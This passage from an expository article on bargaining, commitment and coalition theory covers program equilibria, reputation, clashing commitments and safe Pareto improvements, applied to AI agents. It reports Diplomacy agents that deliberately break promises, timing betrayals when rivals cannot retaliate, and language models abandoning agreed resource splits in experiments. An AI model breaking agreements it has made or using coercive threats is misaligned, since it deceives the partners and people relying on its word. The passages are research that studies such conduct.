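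Some agreements also require a shared lottery. Suppose two players can each fight for a prize or give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each player an average of 5, but if they randomise separately with the same probabilities, each can average at most 3.125. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only separate randomisation.

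Kalai and colleagues let the players run the lottery themselves. Each device submits a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is below one half, the first player fights, and otherwise the second does. For example, 0.6 and 0.7 add to 1.3, which becomes 0.3, so the first player fights. If either player picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other player picks.

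Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that Tennenholtz's equilibria are very brittle. Because his programs compare each other's text, two programs that behave identically but differ by one space would treat each other as defectors. They study programs that run the other program instead, so that programs that act the same get the same treatment.

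The players also have to choose matching commitments. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of possible contracts, who make a sale only if both sign the same one. They expect the players to manage this if they can talk first. But Row and Column prefer different contracts, so they would also have to negotiate over which one to sign.

Finally, a commitment usually has to be visible to influence the other side. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that powerful AI systems might make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions. An audit would have to show the other side that the subagent will follow those instructions and that nobody can replace it before it acts.

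### A reputation for stubbornness

Column may not need a device to make its threat believable if the agents interact over many periods. In Abreu and Pearce's model, Column imitates a stubborn type that demands 4.75 and plays Right until Row gives in. If it switched to Middle, it would gain 1 for that period but reveal that it was pretending. Abreu and Pearce prove that, if the stubborn types never change their behaviour, the first player to reveal that it is pretending ends up with what the other side is offering.

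To see why the imitation works, suppose that Row demands 4 and plays Bottom in the meantime. Row is offering Column 4, and Column is offering Row 2.5. Until one of them gives in, Row gets −3 per period and Column gets 2. Compared with accepting, Row loses 5.5 per period by holding out, while Column loses only 2. If Column eventually gives in, Row gets 1.5 more per period than it would have by accepting. If Row gives in instead, Column gets 0.75 more.

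In equilibrium, each agent gives in at a rate that keeps the other just willing to wait. That rate is the interest rate multiplied by the other's cost of waiting and divided by the other's gain from winning:

| | Other agent's cost of waiting | Other agent's gain from winning | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 2 | 0.75 | 2.67 × interest rate |
| Column | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.67 × interest rate |

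A higher rate of giving in helps Column. If Row expects a rational Column to give in quickly, each period in which Column holds out is stronger evidence that it is stubborn, so Column's reputation for stubbornness grows faster than Row's. In equilibrium, both reputations must reach certainty at the same time, so Row must sometimes give in at the very start. If each agent initially thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the other is stubborn, given the demands they have made, Row gives in immediately about 85% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, Row does so about 98% of the time.

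Column would not win through stubbornness alone. If it demanded 4.25 but played Middle instead of its threat while it waited, Row would lose only 0.5 per period by holding out, while Column would lose 1. Row's reputation would then grow faster, and Column would usually give in first.

In Abreu and Pearce's model, reputation can support the default only if the players consider the relevant stubborn type possible, and the agreement they reach still needs an enforceable contract. Without one, they note, many outcomes remain possible in repeated games even when players might be stubborn, because neither player can guarantee the other a share of future gains.

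Outside options may also cancel out the influence of stubborn types. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, attributes this result to Compte and Jehiel (2002).

### When two commitments clash

Firm commitments can cause problems as well as weak ones, because two agents that can both commit firmly may commit to incompatible demands. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen in which such clashes may be unavoidable if players can attempt commitments only before the talks and the attempts sometimes fail.

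A simple version shows why. Row and Column are dividing 10 units, and each can try to commit to taking everything. Each attempt works half the time, independently of the other. A player who is not committed gives in to one who is, and two uncommitted players split equally. Row's average payoff is:

| | Column tries to commit | Column does not try |
|---|---|---|
| Row tries to commit | 3.75 | 7.5 |
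| Row does not try | 2.5 | 5 |

Row and Column each do better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. Both therefore try, and each gets 3.75 on average instead of 5, because a quarter of the time both attempts succeed and they get nothing. The chance that an attempt will fail gives each agent a reason to try even when the other does. If attempts always worked, Row would get nothing against a committed Column whether it tried or not, so it would have no reason to try too.

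In Dutta's model, players who make incompatible demands each decide whether to back down, which has a cost. They learn their own and each other's costs only after making their demands. In politics, the cost might be a loss of public support. Dutta's example is the campaigner Anna Hazare, who clashed with the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Hazare drew huge public support and would have lost credibility by retreating, while the government had less to lose and eventually backed down.

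If a player who backs down loses either nothing or more than everything at stake, conflict is always a possible equilibrium outcome. If the two players' losses from backing down are also independent, and a large loss is less likely than none, every equilibrium involves some risk of conflict.

The results change if the cost of backing down can also take intermediate values and players observe it with a little noise. Suppose Column demands 9 of the 10 units. Row would get 1 by accepting, so accepting is better for Row than conflict only if backing down costs less than 1. If Column demands 6, the cost must be less than 4. A greedier demand is therefore less likely to succeed. Under these conditions, conflict never occurs in equilibrium if both players face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and likely enough to be high.

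A software agent that cannot depart from its instructions resembles Dutta's all-or-nothing case, where conflict is hardest to rule out. If its principal can override it by accepting a moderate loss, Dutta's other case may be a better guide. Commitments might also decay over time. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models players who first commit to incompatible offers and agree once one commitment decays. Their agreement is more equal when commitments decay faster.

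### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers advanced AI agents that can make commitments that people cannot. Two agents, Alice and Bob, credibly report their demands and what each will do if bargaining fails. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, each follows its reported policy for failure, which might be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. DiGiovanni calls this an outside option policy, but it is a default strategy, because it covers everything an agent does after bargaining fails.

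Each agent's demands and default are set by a program, which can depend on the other agent's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept this. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree, so it ends up fighting a program that insists on 70%.

Much of the strategy takes place before the agents know each other's programs. During this phase, an agent can do three things:

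- Commit to constraints on its program, such as never accepting less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor with particular values.
- Open or close channels through which it would learn about the other agent's commitments.
- Prepare, for example by thinking longer or by developing better ways to make and verify commitments.

An agent can benefit from closing the channel through which it would learn about another agent's commitment, because a commitment influences only an agent that learns about it. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. If Bob expects her to see his commitment and adapt, he has a reason to commit early to a high demand. If she shows him that she won't look, he loses that reason. The danger is that Bob may also refuse to look, and then both may commit without knowing what the other has done.

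In the running game, an agent that commits without knowing whether the other has already committed risks conflict. Suppose Column can safely settle for (4, 4), or it can commit to demanding 4.75 with Right as its default. If Row is still free to choose, it accepts 2.5 and Column gets 4.75. If Row has already committed to accepting nothing below 4, with Bottom as its default, Column gets 2 and Row gets −3. The demand is worth making if Column thinks the chance that Row has committed is below about 27%. But if this particular Row has committed, the demand leads to conflict, even though both commitments are completely credible.

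Column could avoid this by waiting to see Row's program. But Row would then have a reason to write a program that demands more from agents that wait. So DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or that they reach a Nash equilibrium. The agents don't have to commit at the same time or in a single step, and they may not be able to read each other's source code. They may also be able to use programs that renegotiate if their first demands clash.

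The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that agents have no private information in the sense used in theories of war. It also includes only two agents at a time, which leaves out reputation, and it doesn't represent choices by the agents' developers. DiGiovanni doesn't expect imperfect credibility or private information to change the main conclusions about how to prevent conflict. Imperfect credibility matters more for predicting what current agents will do, because they can break agreements as well as clash over them.

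### Experiments with artificial agents

An early test of broken agreements used Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players negotiate, then move simultaneously. The rules don't make promises binding. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents that played well but could not communicate, and gave them two protocols for making agreements. Under one, a pair could agree not to attack each other on the next turn. Under the other, they could agree on their exact moves.

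The agents simulated how the game might continue with and without a deal and used the Nash bargaining solution to look for good agreements. Their default was to play as they would have anyway. When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that did not. With peace agreements alone, they won up to 56% more often.

Kramár and colleagues then added deviators, which made agreements but were free to break them. The more sophisticated deviators assumed their partners would keep their promises and chose the best reply. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

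Two other kinds of agent responded to broken agreements. One refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game, which reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. The other, called a sanctioning agent, began to maximise its own chance of winning minus the deviator's, the same kind of difference that players maximise when choosing threats under the coco value. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

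One deviator, playing against six sanctioning agents, was tuned to choose the best time to break an agreement. It kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and 99.7% of its agreements on exact moves. When it did break a peace agreement, it waited until turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns, by which time the others had less ability to retaliate. It won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents with peace agreements, and 1.0% more often with agreements on exact moves.

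These results depend on agents that punish even when doing so hurts their own chances, a behaviour Kramár and colleagues built in. They found that these agents could have reasons to stop punishing or to start breaking agreements themselves, so the arrangement was only close to an equilibrium. The punishment thus has the same credibility problem as Column's threat to play Right.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) avoided broken agreements by having the environment enforce them. In each round of their Markov commitment games, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, they carry out the proposals; otherwise, they all choose their actions independently. Agents learn through trial and error what to propose, when to commit and what to do without an agreement.

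Zhu and colleagues' agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives −1 each and mutual defection gives −2 each. They learned to propose and commit to cooperation, and to reject proposals in which they would cooperate while the other defected. Without a joint commitment, their probability of cooperating fell to zero. Agents trained separately without a commitment mechanism also ended up defecting.

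In another game, no single round could benefit both agents. Either one got 2 and the other lost 1, or both got 0. When agents could commit to plans covering several rounds, they learned to take turns, which gave each a total of 1 every two rounds. The same approach worked in a game where agents contribute to a shared fund. Agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals in groups of two, three, five and ten.

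For the larger groups, training included an extra term that penalised proposals expected to leave any agent worse off than independent play. This encouraged agents to look for improvements on the disagreement point. The agents also had little reason to develop threat defaults. When no agreement was in force, training rewarded moves that served their own interests, and they could not base those moves on who had refused or what anyone had proposed.

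Agreements between language models can fail even when the models have talked at length. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models drew on a shared pool of resources for private projects. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. In each round, each model sent up to five messages, and then both placed their orders simultaneously. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing. The experiment included 720 games of four rounds each.

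When their goals conflicted most, pairs of models that could talk achieved 63.2% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18.0% for pairs that could not. Nothing enforced what the models said, and at least one model abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of all rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds where the pair ordered too much. These two rates are approximate, because another language model identified the cases and its labels agreed only moderately with human judgements on a sample of 40 rounds.

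Some of the failures looked like ordinary deviations. A model would propose a plan, its partner would accept, and the proposer would then order something more profitable for itself. In other cases, the model seemed to have lost track of its promise. It worked out a new order from scratch in its private reasoning, without mentioning the division it had proposed. Explicit threats were rare, and threatening language appeared in only 2.4% of rounds.

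Yao and colleagues also ran 120 games in which GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could see each other's projects from the start. Excess orders fell from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds, but the rate of abandoned agreements barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%. A model can know what the other side wants and still not do what it agreed to. The study did not test flagship models, and newer ones may keep better track of their promises. For models that forget, software that copies the agreed quantities into the order would probably work better than a penalty, because a penalty deters only an agent that remembers what it promised.

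## Three or more players

In the commitment games that Zhu and colleagues designed, a single refusal cancelled the joint plan, and every agent then acted independently. This is the only possible result when there are two agents, but if one of three refuses, the other two can still make a deal with each other. An agent considering refusal therefore needs to know everyone's default strategies and also predict what the others would agree to without it.

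In *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra (2013) illustrate the problem with three firms negotiating a cartel. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output. A cartel of all three would sell 6 units at a price of 6 and earn 36, or 12 each. If one firm stays out and the other two act together, each side sells 4 units at a price of 4. The outsider then earns 16 and the other two earn 8 each. If all three compete separately, each sells 3 units at a price of 3 and earns 9.

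The disagreement point (9, 9, 9) gives the firms' payoffs if nobody agrees on anything, but what a single firm gets by refusing depends on whether the other two stay together. A firm that expects them to stay together should refuse, because it would earn 16 instead of the 12 it would get by joining. However, those two would earn more by competing separately (9 each) than by staying together (8 each). If they split up, the firm that refused gets 9 and would have done better to join.

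### What the others do after a refusal

A coalition is a subset of the players who reach an agreement among themselves. In 1983, Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz proposed four ways to test whether a set of coalitions is stable, which Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, restates in simpler terms:

- Gamma: when some members leave a coalition, the rest of it breaks up into single players.
- Delta: the rest of it stays together.
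- Alpha: members leave only if they have an arrangement that benefits them however everyone else regroups.
- Beta: members leave if, however everyone else regroups, they can find some arrangement that benefits them.

The three-firm cartel is stable under the gamma test but not under the delta test. Leaving a coalition is hardest to justify under the alpha test, so any set of coalitions that is stable under another test is also stable under alpha.

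These tests concern which agents group together. When the moves of agents outside a group also matter, we need an assumption about how they will play. Okada's *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games* compares several such assumptions in a Prisoner's Dilemma for three agents. If all three cooperate, they get 2 each. If one defects, it gets 6 and the others get 0. If two defect, they get 3 each and the third gets −2. If all three defect, they get 1 each. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the others do.

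Okada also considers a version in which universal defection gives −1 each instead of 1. An agent that refuses to join the others and defects gets:

| What the other two do | Universal defection gives 1 | Universal defection gives −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt the refuser as much as they can | 1 | −1 |
| Play their own best replies | 1 | −1 |
| Make a deal with each other | 1 | 3 |

In the original game, the other two have nothing to gain from a deal, so they both defect. In the harsher version, they prefer to toss a coin to decide which of them cooperates. They then get 0.5 each on average, and the refuser gets 3, more than the 2 it would get from full cooperation. Making failure worse for everyone has therefore made refusal more attractive. Under the side-payment formula, by contrast, lowering everyone's disagreement payoff by the same amount changes nothing, because the formula assumes that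 no smaller group can make a deal.

The core is the set of feasible payoffs that no coalition can improve on for all its members. Which payoffs are in the core depends on what the outsiders, the agents not in the coalition, do. In the harsher game, (2, 2, 2) is in the core if outsiders hurt the coalition as much as they can or play their own best replies. If outsiders bargain with each other, every agent can get 3 by refusing, but the three agents can get at most 6 in total, so the core is empty.

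The worst-case assumption goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Critics such as Herbert Scarf objected that it lets outsiders make threats that would hurt themselves if carried out. Row might doubt that Column would play Right for the same reason. Okada instead assumes that the outsiders bargain by the same rule as everyone else.

He supports this with a bargaining game in which a randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition and a joint plan. If an agent refuses, talks may break down, and the agents then play an equilibrium of the underlying game. When all the agents reach an agreement together, it approaches the Nash solution with that equilibrium as the disagreement point as the risk of breakdown shrinks, and agents that are more likely to propose get more weight. All the agents can agree together at every stage of the talks only if the Nash solution is in the core under Okada's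 assumption about outsiders. Otherwise, smaller coalitions can form, and some of the possible gains are generally lost.

With three or more players, waste can persist even though every group is free to sign any agreement it likes. Ray and Vohra note in their survey that two fully informed players who can sign binding agreements don't have this problem.

### Agreements that a pair would leave

Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can be unstable even when a stable agreement exists. In his example, each of three agents picks an option that produces payoffs for all of them, and an agent's total is the sum of what it gets from the three choices. Each cell lists the payoffs to agents 1, 2 and 3:

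| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's choice | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Agent 2's choice | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Agent 3's choice | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Option 1 is best for each agent individually, so the equilibrium is (3, 3, 3). Option 1 is also each agent's best threat, because it gives the others nothing.

With a disagreement point of (3, 3, 3), the Nash solution is about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). To reach it, agents 1 and 2 choose option 3 two thirds of the time and option 2 otherwise, while agent 3 always chooses option 1. Agent 3 gains twice as much as either of the others, although it does nothing for them. The Nash solution gives it more because each unit of payoff that agents 1 and 2 give up in total adds 2 to agent 3's payoff.

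Agents 1 and 2 would do better without agent 3. If both choose option 2, they get at least 5 each whatever agent 3 does. The agreement (5, 5, 3) is stable, but the Nash rule can't select it because agent 3 gains nothing, which makes the product of the gains zero. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't solve this, because it also gives the largest gain to agent 3, which has the highest aspiration payoff.

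In another of Treutlein's examples, the equilibrium itself is the obstacle:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's choice | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Agent 2's choice | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Agent 3's choice | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 each have a project of their own (option 1) that also benefits agent 3, and a shared project (option 2) that doesn't. In equilibrium, everyone chooses option 1 and the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). If agents 1 and 2 choose their shared project instead, they get 8 each and agent 3 gets 5.

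Suppose agents outside a deal play their equilibrium strategies. Agent 3 can then get 15 by refusing, so any stable agreement has to give it at least that much. This leaves at most about 12.67 for agents 1 and 2 together. Each of them can get 5 alone, so neither can end up with more than about 7.67. Both would rather leave and take 8 each, so no agreement is stable.

But agent 3's 15 depends on the other two never cooperating, and they have good reason to cooperate. Treutlein therefore suggests another disagreement point, which gives each agent the best payoff it can get when the others respond in the allowed way that is worst for it. He allows only choices that would be Pareto optimal for some coalition containing the agent that makes them. The others can thus make deals that happen to hurt an agent, but they can't waste their own payoffs to punish it. He proves that some stable agreement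 always exists if outsiders behave this way and payoffs add up as in these examples.

For the game with the shared project, the new point is (5, 5, 5), which no longer rules out the stable agreement (8, 8, 5). Treutlein presents the point as a way to reach a stable solution, but the Nash rule still selects an unstable one, (7, 7, 11), which agents 1 and 2 would leave to get 8 each. In the other game, the new point is still (3, 3, 3), so the unstable Nash solution doesn't change. A better disagreement point isn't enough here, because the bargaining rule also has to take account of what the pair can do.

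### Coalitions' threats as limits

Ray and Vohra's 2024 formula subtracts each player's disagreement payoff from what that player gets under an agreement, as Nash's rule does, but uses a coalition's threat only to rule out agreements that the coalition would leave. It treats that threat much as "deal me out" treats an individual's outside option.

In their main example, rescaled to larger units, three agents can make 10 together, agents 1 and 2 can make 8 without agent 3, and every other group makes nothing. All disagreement payoffs are zero. An equal division would give each agent 3.33, but agents 1 and 2 would leave because they would get only 6.67 between them. If they can threaten to leave with any division of their 8, the best remaining agreement gives them 4 each and agent 3 gets 2.

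Subtracting the pair's threat would give a different answer. Agents 1 and 2 would first set aside 4 each, and all three would then share the remaining 2 equally, for payoffs of (4.67, 4.67, 0.67). If the pair could make only 6, Agents 1 and 2 would have no reason to leave an equal division, so Ray and Vohra's rule would give each of the three agents 3.33. Subtraction would still favor the pair, with payoffs of (4.33, 4.33, 1.33).

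Ray and Vohra derive this asymmetry from the expansion axiom. Suppose only two agreements are possible, no coalition would leave either, and the rule allows the players to choose one of them, x. Each player's payoffs in both agreements are then multiplied by a factor greater than 1, which can differ between players, while the coalitions' threats stay the same. The axiom requires that the rule still allow x for at least one set of such factors.

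Nash's scale invariance lets us change each player's unit of payoff, so enlarging the agreements while the threats stay fixed is equivalent to shrinking the threats while the agreements stay fixed. Ray and Vohra show that one can keep shrinking the threats until they disappear. The choice between two agreements that no coalition would leave must then be the same as it would be without coalitions, where Nash's rule applies. A coalition's threat can therefore only remove agreements from consideration. An individual disagreement payoff is different because the usual axioms require the players to measure their gains from it even when there are no coalitions.

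In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, subtraction breaks the axiom. Agents 1 and 2 can leave and share 2 units, and the possible agreements are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4). Suppose a rule subtracts 1, their average share if they leave, from the payoffs of agents 1 and 2. The products are then 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4, a tie, so the rule allows both agreements. If the payoffs double to (6, 6, 2) and (4, 4, 8) and the rule still subtracts 1, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, so the rule allows only the second agreement. Ray and Vohra show that every other expansion breaks the tie the same way.

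They regard the axiom as mild because it matters only in a tie. But it is least convincing to someone who thinks that a strong pair deserves more even when the pair would not leave. Such a person would expect the choice to shift as the stakes grow, because the pair's threat stays the same and so becomes less important.

Ray and Vohra argue that agents 1 and 2 would have to bargain over their 8 by the same rule as everyone else, so their only believable threat is to leave with 4 each. Agent 3 can then keep the group together by making sure that just one of them gets 4, so the solution becomes (4, 3, 3) or (3, 4, 3). In Treutlein's example with the unstable Nash solution, where agents 1 and 2 would settle on 5 each, the same reasoning gives (5, 4, 3.67) or (4, 5, 3.67).

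The prediction (4, 3, 3) seems fragile, because agent 2 could offer agent 1 a split of the pair's 8 that gives agent 1 4.5 and agent 2 3.5, and both would gain. Ray and Vohra rule this out because the two would end up with 4 each once they started bargaining, so agent 1 would gain nothing. If software agents can immediately sign a contract for that split, (4, 4, 2) looks like the safer prediction.

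### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a different approach in 1953, based on what each agent adds to the groups it could join. If the agents join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which it increases what the group can make, an agent's Shapley value is the average amount it receives over all possible orders.

In the example with 10 units, agent 3 adds 2 if it arrives last and nothing otherwise. It is last in a third of the orders, so its value is 0.67. Agents 1 and 2 get 4.67 each. Subtracting the pair's threat gives the same result here.

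The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the payments add up to the total the players earn together, interchangeable players are paid the same, a player that never adds anything is paid nothing, and when two games are combined, each player's payment is the sum of its payments in the two games.

*Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) describes a bargaining procedure that leads to the same payoffs. A randomly chosen agent proposes a division, which takes effect only if all the others accept it. If any of them refuses, there is some chance that the proposer drops out with nothing and the rest start again without it.

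The calculation is easiest if a rejected proposer always drops out. When agent 1 or agent 2 proposes, the other two can make nothing without it, so it keeps all 10. When agent 3 proposes, the others could make 8 without it and would expect 4 each, so it offers them 4 each and keeps 2. On average, agent 1 gets (10 + 0 + 4)/3 = 4.67, and agent 3 gets 0.67. If rejected proposers rarely drop out, the averages are the same, but every proposal is close to these averages, so who goes first matters little.

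When only the full group can produce anything, the same procedure leads to the Nash solution, whether or not side payments are possible. The same kind of bargaining can therefore lead to both Nash's and Shapley's solutions, which can differ because smaller groups can gain something on their own.

### Threats and bystanders

None of this requires an agent to try to hurt another. In the earlier example, the side-payment formula splits 12 units among three agents as (4, 4, 4). Suppose that no smaller group can make anything, and that agent 1 then finds a way to reduce agent 2's payoff by 3 units if the talks fail, without changing its own. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0, 0) to (0, −3, 0), and the surplus rises from 12 to 15. Each agent gains 5 over its disagreement payoff, so the new agreement is (5, 2, 5).

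Agent 2 loses 2 units, and agents 1 and 3 gain equally, although agent 3 made no threat. If agent 1 would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat, the agreement would be (4.33, 2.33, 5.33). Agent 1 would gain only 0.33 and agent 3 would gain 1.33, so if both could make the threat, each would prefer that the other make it.

With n agents, a threat against one of them benefits the threatener under this formula only if carrying it out would make the victim lose more than n − 1 times as much as the threatener. In a group of ten, the victim would have to lose more than nine times as much. If the threat would hurt all the others equally, it is enough for each of them to lose more than the threatener. Treutlein expects that the threat game would still have an equilibrium, but perhaps not a unique one, so its outcome may be harder to predict than with two players.

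In 1963, John Harsanyi extended Nash's theory of threats to n players in a way that removes the bystander's gain. He considered every way of dividing the players into two opposing groups. As in the coco value, each group tries to maximise its own total payoff minus the other's, and the difference it achieves is its threat power. *Cooperative Strategic Games* gives a formula for Harsanyi's value. For each group size, the formula averages the threat power of all groups of that size that contain the player. The player's value is the average of these figures over all sizes.

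When agent 1 can take 3 from agent 2 at no cost, the calculation is:

| | Alone | Average in pairs | All three | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Agent 2 | −3 | −1.5 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

Agent 1 now keeps the whole gain of 1.5, just as it would with two players. Agent 3 gets nothing extra because it is equally likely to be on agent 1's side or agent 2's when they oppose each other.

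The same paper applies the formula to an official who can demand bribes. Many people each need the official's approval for a project worth 1 unit. If the official decides on each project separately, the official's value is half the total. If the official can only approve all the projects or none, the value falls to about a quarter. When most of the applicants are on the official's side, blocking everything would hurt that side more than the other, so the threat is useful only when most applicants are on the other side. The plain side-payment formula would give the official the same value in both cases, because no project goes ahead at the disagreement point in either.

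Adding a second official can increase or reduce the total that officials extract. Two officials together get about 42% if both have to approve the projects, but about 8% if approval from either is enough, because then neither can block the projects alone.

An agent with no moves of its own can also end up transferring some of its payoff to the others. In another example from the paper, agents 1 and 2 each choose between two moves, and agent 3 has none. Each of the three agents gets 2 if agents 1 and 2 both choose the better move, 1 if both choose the other, and 0 if they choose differently. Harsanyi's value is about (2.22, 2.22, 1.56), so agent 3 transfers about 0.22 to each of the others, in effect so that they don't spoil the outcome.

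In *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2010) model bargaining among n players in which proposers commit to threats. With side payments, they again find links to the Shapley value. Without them, they show that the usual description of a game, which lists only what each coalition can achieve, may be inadequate even for simple trade.

Equilibrium defaults are harder to extend to larger groups. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor considers dividing the surplus by the Shapley value, but this requires knowing what each coalition could get without the other players. Diffractor leaves open whether the coalition faces everyone else as a single opponent or as separate individuals, and either game can have many equilibria.

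### Many agents over many rounds

Harsanyi's value requires a calculation for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible coalitions of n agents. Twelve agents can form 4,095 coalitions. The task is harder when the agents interact repeatedly and their moves affect which situation they face next.

*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2023) extends the value to such games in two ways. One method calculates each coalition's threat power over the whole future, then combines the results. The other applies Harsanyi's formula in each situation, assuming the agents will do the same in later ones. The two methods give the same payoffs with two agents but can differ with three.

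Chen and colleagues tested both methods on small grid games. The methods usually identified the same agents as stronger, but could produce substantially different payments between agents, especially when the agents' positions were unequal. For a game with 12 agents, calculations based on a random sample of coalitions were much faster and had relatively small errors. Even with sampling, the agents would have to agree on a method before they could agree on the payments.

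## Agreements that do not need a known default

Agents that have settled on a bargaining rule can still disagree about the disagreement point, and this can prevent any deal. Take two drivers in a game of Chicken. As before, each driver gets 3 if both swerve, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A crash now gives them −9 each. Suppose each driver plans to go straight and is 90% sure that the other will swerve. Without a deal, each expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6, or 7.2 between them, but no outcome of the game totals more than 6. Any fixed deal, including a coin toss over who swerves, therefore looks worse than no deal to at least one of them.

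Both drivers are wrong, since they are about to crash, but neither knows it. Asking them what they expect doesn't help, because a driver can hold out for a better deal by claiming to be sure of winning.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for agreements that avoid this dispute. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves no player worse off, however they would have played it by default. The players don't have to assign probabilities to the default outcomes or even discuss them.

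In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If both countries demand the desert with armies, they fight a devastating war. An army is worth having whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. The parliaments therefore expect both commissions to raise armies, but they don't know which of them will demand the desert.

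The parliaments can agree to instruct their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same choice as before and assign the same payoffs to its outcomes. If they would have gone to war, they now end up in a harmless stand-off. If one would have taken the desert while the other refrained, that still happens. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones, since otherwise a country could profit by arming.

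The argument needs two assumptions about how the commissions play:

- They never use a strictly dominated move, and they would play the same way if that move didn't exist.
- They play two games the same way if the games have the same structure, meaning that one becomes the other when we rename the moves and change the zero and unit of each player's payoffs.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions very weak, but the first excludes threat defaults. In the Row and Column game, Middle dominates Right, so the assumption implies that Column never plays Right. That is reasonable for an agent that can't commit, but not for one that has chosen Right as its default to get a better deal.

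The second assumption resembles Nash's scale invariance, and people who care about equal earnings, like the participants in the chicken-farm experiment, may violate it. A language model might also react differently to a "war" and a "stand-off" with identical payoffs.

The same reasoning can help a third party choose which game two agents will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) treats predicting which equilibrium players will reach as an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem, but some games can be compared without that prediction. If every payoff x in one version of Chicken becomes 2x + 4 in another, and no payoff x is below −4, both drivers do at least as well in the second version, whatever they would have done in the first.

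### Surrogate goals

The surrogate goal is an older form of the idea. Tobias Baumann wrote about it in 2017 as a way to deflect threats, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A principal gives its agent a new goal that the agent cares about slightly more than the principal's real one, so anyone who wants to threaten the agent does better to threaten the new goal.

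In the earlier example, Alice has a button that destroys Bob's $10,000. Suppose Bob hands his decisions to an agent that dislikes having a certain worthless file deleted slightly more than losing the money. Alice now threatens to delete the file instead. The agent gives in as often as Bob would have, so Alice does no worse than before. But if the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob keeps his money.

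One player can sometimes make a safe Pareto improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players each send a robot to work on project 1 or project 2. The second robot manages a shared resource and can control access to it or leave it open. The first robot can steal from the resource or not.

| | Control, project 1 | Control, project 2 | Free, project 1 | Free, project 2 |
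|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal, project 1 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Steal, project 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Refrain, project 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Refrain, project 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 5 |

By default, the first robot steals, so the second controls access, and they play the game in the top-left corner. The first player can instead commit its robot not to steal, and to choose between the projects as if its payoffs were still the 4, 1, 1 and 2 of that corner. The second robot then leaves access free. The second robot's payoffs are each 1 higher than before, so its choice of project has the same structure. Both players do better than they would by default, whichever projects the robots would have chosen.

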